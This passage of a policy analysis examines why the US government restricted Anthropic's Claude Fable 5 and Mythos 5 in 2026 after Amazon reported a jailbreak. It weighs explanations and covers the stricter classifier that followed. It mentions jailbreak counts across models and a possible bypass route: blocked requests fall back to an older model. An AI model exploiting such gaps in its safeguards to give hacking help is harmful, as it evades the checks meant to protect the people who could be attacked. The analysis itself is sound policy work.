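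About 100 security professionals, from companies such as Nvidia, Google and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. As Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune, they argued that models like Mythos are good but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that defenders needed them. Moussouris signed too but noted that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report. Many of the signers probably use such models at work, so the letter is better evidence of what they feared losing than of how serious the jailbreak was.

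### What else could explain the restriction?

A jailbreak alone can't explain the restriction, because the government tolerated many others. It restricted the model that resisted best in tests by 0DIN, which catalogues jailbreaks. 0DIN found that 130 jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and only 11 on Fable 5, although the shutdown cut short its tests of Fable. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that Amazon found the behaviour in every leading model it tested, including its own. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

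Fable differed from those models in the capabilities its safeguards restricted. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Kahn notes that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated environments that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking.

Fear of these abilities would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Organisations with Mythos 5 already have a version with fewer safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable is of little use to them. The department may also have found it simpler to control both versions together.

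But the government had known about Mythos's abilities since April. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told officials about the planned release several times and that the officials had not objected. Fear of the model therefore can't explain why the government acted on June 12 and not before June 9, but Amazon's report can.

Anthropic's warnings probably made the report sound worse. The company had limited the release of Mythos in April and, according to Sacks, lobbied the government to regulate it as a cyberweapon. Anthropic had also told officials that Fable was safe to release because of its safeguards, and then had to persuade them within hours that a gap in those safeguards hardly mattered.

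Days earlier, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that pose "unacceptable risks" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). But he also wanted outside assessments and protection against arbitrary decisions, and the order showed no sign of either.

### Was it about China?

*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported, citing one unnamed person, that officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. In Nolan's retelling, officials suspected that the group had used Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti's updated article does not say that. It is plausible that outsiders had gained access, since Tom's Hardware reports that unauthorised users reached Mythos in April.

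Export controls make more sense as a response to fear of foreign access than to fear of jailbreaks. On paper, the order cut off hospitals in Britain but let American criminals keep using Fable. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models.

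That wording may reflect only what the law requires. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick what facts supported the finding of an "unacceptable risk" of military intelligence use, which they took to be the regulation's test. Officials may also have chosen export controls because they are quick to impose. Rozenshtein explains that the department can impose them by letter, without the usual public consultation, although it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export.

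Sacks's account also fits better with a jailbreak being the cause. He wrote that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model altogether. Neither request would make much sense if officials were mainly trying to keep foreigners out.

### Was it about the Pentagon?

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Sacks wrote that anyone who linked the export controls to this dispute was wrong. But Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris had not helped, because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat".

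The dispute was months old, so it explains the date no better than fear of Mythos does. But it could explain why the talks collapsed within a day and why officials threatened prosecution.

On June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats this as settling whether the government had singled out Anthropic. It only partly answers that question, because the government asked OpenAI to delay a launch but forced Anthropic to recall a product that people were already using.

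The government then cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8, even though the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests on the model. The jailbreak Amazon found in Fable was apparently narrow. Officials may have thought GPT-5.6 was less dangerous than Mythos, or preferred OpenAI's response to their concerns. If neither is true, they seem to have held Anthropic to a stricter standard.

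Amazon's report most likely triggered the restriction, but only because officials already feared what Mythos could do. They would probably have ignored the same report about a weaker model. They seem to have turned a request into an order because Amodei was unwilling to withdraw Fable at once, and his company's bad relations with the administration probably contributed.

### What did publicity add?

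Officials restricted Claude Fable 5 in response to a private report from Amazon, a company they trusted, rather than to publicity about the jailbreak. The public seems to have first heard of Amazon's findings when Anthropic announced that the models were no longer available. Amazon's chief executive could speak to the Treasury secretary the same day, which most people who find jailbreaks can't do.

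Earlier publicity may have had an indirect effect, because officials had been hearing about Mythos since April. But that news was about what the model could do, not jailbreaks.

Once the order became public, much of the reaction was about the government's power over AI, and hardly any was about whether safeguards work. Nolan reports that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the order a "wake-up call" about depending on other countries' technology. According to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and promoted it as a model businesses anywhere could download.

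Publicity may have helped end the restriction sooner. The open letter and the four House members' letter both followed news reports, and the House members asked for a reply by June 26, the day the department began to relax the controls. The matching date could easily be a coincidence, since Anthropic and the government had been negotiating for two weeks. Voters probably applied little pressure, because most people in a poll that month did not know enough about the dispute to have an opinion.

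### A stricter classifier

To restore access to Fable, Anthropic worked with the government on a new safety classifier. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would make the model worse for defenders, and she seems to have been right about that.

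The new classifier may not have improved safety much. When it blocks a request, Fable passes the request to the older Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8 also refuses, an attacker may get much the same help. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was harmless, the main benefit of the fix was to end the dispute.

Anthropic also writes that researchers at CAISI, the government's own testers, considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", though this is Anthropic's summary of their view. If the researchers already held that view on June 12, either the people who decided on the restriction had not asked them or strong safeguards were not enough to prevent it.

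For future models, the company also promised the government early access, jailbreak alerts, staff and computing power for testing, and advance copies of its reports on misuse. In his June 26 letter, Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work with the government on "releases" as well, but didn't elaborate (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). He reserved the right to change the controls again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

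### Licensing in practice

President Trump's June 2 order created a voluntary review of new models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the US restricted Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic did not do as officials asked. One person told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House."

Conner called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Lawfare, October 2026). He had made the argument at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, August 2026), citing OpenAI's limited launch as evidence that the threat was working. He conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objected that the president had taken control of releases without authority from Congress and almost entirely in secret.

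Conner's think tank is on the left, but people on the right reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) notes that its author had called the June 2 order an involuntary approval regime when Trump signed it, before the jailbreak. If that was correct, the licensing system already existed, and the jailbreak gave the government an occasion to show that the system was compulsory.

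Unlike a normal licensing system, this one has no published standards. Recorded Future's *The Shift* (2026) points out that the government never identified a threshold that made Fable riskier than comparable models, so developers can't tell which jailbreak will bring the next restriction. The government reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but still had not published it in October. The law firm Spencer Fane reports that five senators wrote to the administration on August 3 to demand answers. The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

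Supporters of the restriction think it did not go far enough. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) praises the government for keeping powerful hacking tools from America's adversaries, but notes that the controls named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A successor to Mythos reportedly finished training in late June, and the controls did not stop Anthropic's foreign employees from using it.

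### Which beliefs did each side act on?

The officials acted as if the model could be made safe. They asked for a repair and let the model return once they had one. Sacks called the flaw serious but thought Anthropic could easily fix it, which is close to believing that companies can simply patch jailbreaks.

US officials' first reaction implied that a model as capable as Fable should have no jailbreaks. No developer can currently meet that standard, and an official who insisted on it could soon decide that safeguards are useless. The government accepted imperfect safeguards when it lifted the controls, since Anthropic still expected people to find more jailbreaks.

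Anthropic treated this jailbreak as trivial, but it took safety in general seriously. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, even though customers disliked the policy. Sacks's criticism still has some merit, because a company that feared Mythos as much as Anthropic said it did could have paused Fable for a few days while it argued its case.

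Neither side treated safety as a matter of offensive content. Their whole disagreement was about hacking.

### What evidence would settle the cause?

The most useful fact would be the date officials began drafting the letter. If they started before June 11, Amazon's report can't have triggered the restriction, though it may have supplied a justification. Nolan reports that one unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. The request could have been routine, or officials could already have been looking for a reason to act.

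Amazon's report and the NSA's review would show whether officials had evidence of anything worse than the narrow jailbreak Anthropic described. If the NSA had found a way to unlock most of Mythos's abilities, the order would look much more reasonable. If it had only repeated Amazon's demonstration, fear of the model or dislike of the company must have had more influence on the order.

Notes from the calls on June 12 would show what officials told Amodei and how he replied. Digital Today reports three calls with about six senior officials, so several people could have kept notes. The four House members asked Lutnick for some of this information, including when the government first contacted Anthropic, whether it gave the company a chance to fix the problem, and whether it tested other models against the same standard.

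The Pentagon dispute will be the hardest cause to test, since officials are unlikely to have put such a motive in writing. The best evidence would come from how they treat other companies. If researchers find a similar jailbreak in an equally capable model from OpenAI or Google, and the government gives that company two weeks to fix it while the model stays online, the dispute will look like a much more important cause of Fable's restriction.
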